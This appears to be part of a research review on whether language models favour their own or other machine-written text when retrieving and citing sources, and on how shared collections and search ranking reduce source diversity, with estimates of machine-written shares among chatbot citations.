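### Do models favour their own text?

Druck and Smith examined citations in the second round of Replace One, when one self-written article competed with the original references. The citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for originals that an AI detector classed as machine-written, and 7.4% for human-written originals.

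GPT-5.2 rated the self-written articles as more relevant, better organised and more direct, which might explain why they were cited more often. The researchers therefore compared only references with full marks on all three qualities. Self-written articles were still cited 38.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for originals. After the researchers controlled for eight quality scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while machine authorship in general added nothing.

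This suggests that quality, at least as measured by GPT-5.2, doesn't explain most of the gap. But it doesn't show that a model recognises its own style. The self-written article gives the model's own answer to the exact question, and it also summarises the original references because that answer drew on them. Articles based on another model's answers could help separate these explanations, but Druck and Smith did not test any.

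An earlier experiment suggests that the type of passage matters. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B pairs of passages containing the same correct answer and asked which passage they had used. When the models had paraphrased human passages, neither clearly preferred its own overall. When they had written passages directly from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose its own 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on another, while Llama chose its own 38% and 57% of the time. Druck and Smith's articles are closer to these question-specific passages than to the paraphrases.

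Models may also share a preference for machine-written text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models tended to prefer the machine-written version, whichever model had written it. Their extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

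If this shared preference extends to retrieval, articles from many different models could still make answers more alike. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) offers some support. In its experiment, eleven models from three companies chose up to ten research papers from random sets of 30. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company.

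The evidence on whether search systems favour machine-written pages is mixed. Druck and Smith found little difference between machine-written and human-written originals. But *User First Intelligence* (2026) mentions an audit in which Google's AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often, even after the researchers accounted for search rank.

### Several models sharing one collection

Different models can converge when they retrieve from the same collection. Wang, Pang and colleagues started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies and asked three models for one sentence on Bitcoin's prospects. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the collection and added one answer. By the end, about 90% of the collection was machine-written.

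The researchers used embeddings to measure how far apart the models' average answers were. The overall distance fell from more than 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers also became much less varied. In the final examples, all three models mentioned mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base, regulation, market volatility and security concerns, mostly in the same words.

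The models read random posts, so this convergence did not depend on a search engine favouring machine-written text. But the prompts also grew from about ten posts to about 100, and this could account for some of the convergence, because large random samples tend to resemble each other more than small ones. The experiment also covered only one question.

Search ranking can further reduce diversity. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, had five models answer factual questions and add their texts to a shared collection for ten rounds. The top five search results became more alike, as measured by Self-BLEU, before levelling off. Human writing fell below 10% of the top 50 results, partly because the models added five texts per question in each round, eventually enough to fill all 50 places.

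The first round gives better evidence about ranking. When the collection had only five machine-written texts per question, most search methods already gave them more than half of the top five places. This might reflect relevance as well as bias, since the models had written the texts to answer those exact questions.

Accuracy can stay stable even when sources become less diverse. Chen, He and colleagues found that answer accuracy stayed roughly stable, and Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found the same with newer models. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added 20 articles for each question that GPT-5-nano had written by combining those pages. The articles made up 67% of the final collection but about 80% of the top ten search results. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.7% with a keyword-based search and rose from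 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model ranked the results.

Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in source diversity, but they measured who wrote the sources, not how similar the sources or answers were. Their result shows that accuracy tests could miss a shift towards machine-written sources, but it doesn't show that the answers became more repetitive.

### How much retrieved text is machine-written?

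Chatbots already cite many machine-written pages, though estimates vary widely. Druck and Smith checked the pages ChatGPT cited in response to their questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, tested a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from across the web.

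| Pages tested | Share classed as machine-written |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT references, Druck and Smith, January 2026 | 38.9% |
| ChatGPT references, Druck and Smith, June 2026 | 42.7% |
| Sources from four chatbots, Allaham and Diakopoulos | About 16% |
| Random web pages, Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pages in that sample published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |

The type of question explains part of the gap between the chatbot studies. In June, Druck and Smith's figure was 45.8% for comparison questions but 27.5% for editorial ones. Their figures also include pages that their detector labelled "mixed", and AI detectors make mistakes.

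None of these figures measures how often a model retrieves an article based on its own answer to the same question. That process drove the collapse in Druck and Smith's simulations, but they could not identify such articles among the original references. A person might also use a chatbot's list of recommendations but write the article themselves. An AI detector would probably miss that article, even though it could have a similar effect on later answers.

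The simulations also assume that no new human writing enters the collection. In Search, a question that began with ten references would have nearly 30 articles from the model itself by the final round, but no new articles from people or other models. Machine-written text has stayed at around half of new online articles since early 2025, according to Graphite's count, reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Druck and Smith argue that the machine-written share of the web is still likely to grow because such text is cheap to produce. A more realistic simulation based on Graphite's count would add about as many new human articles as machine-written ones.
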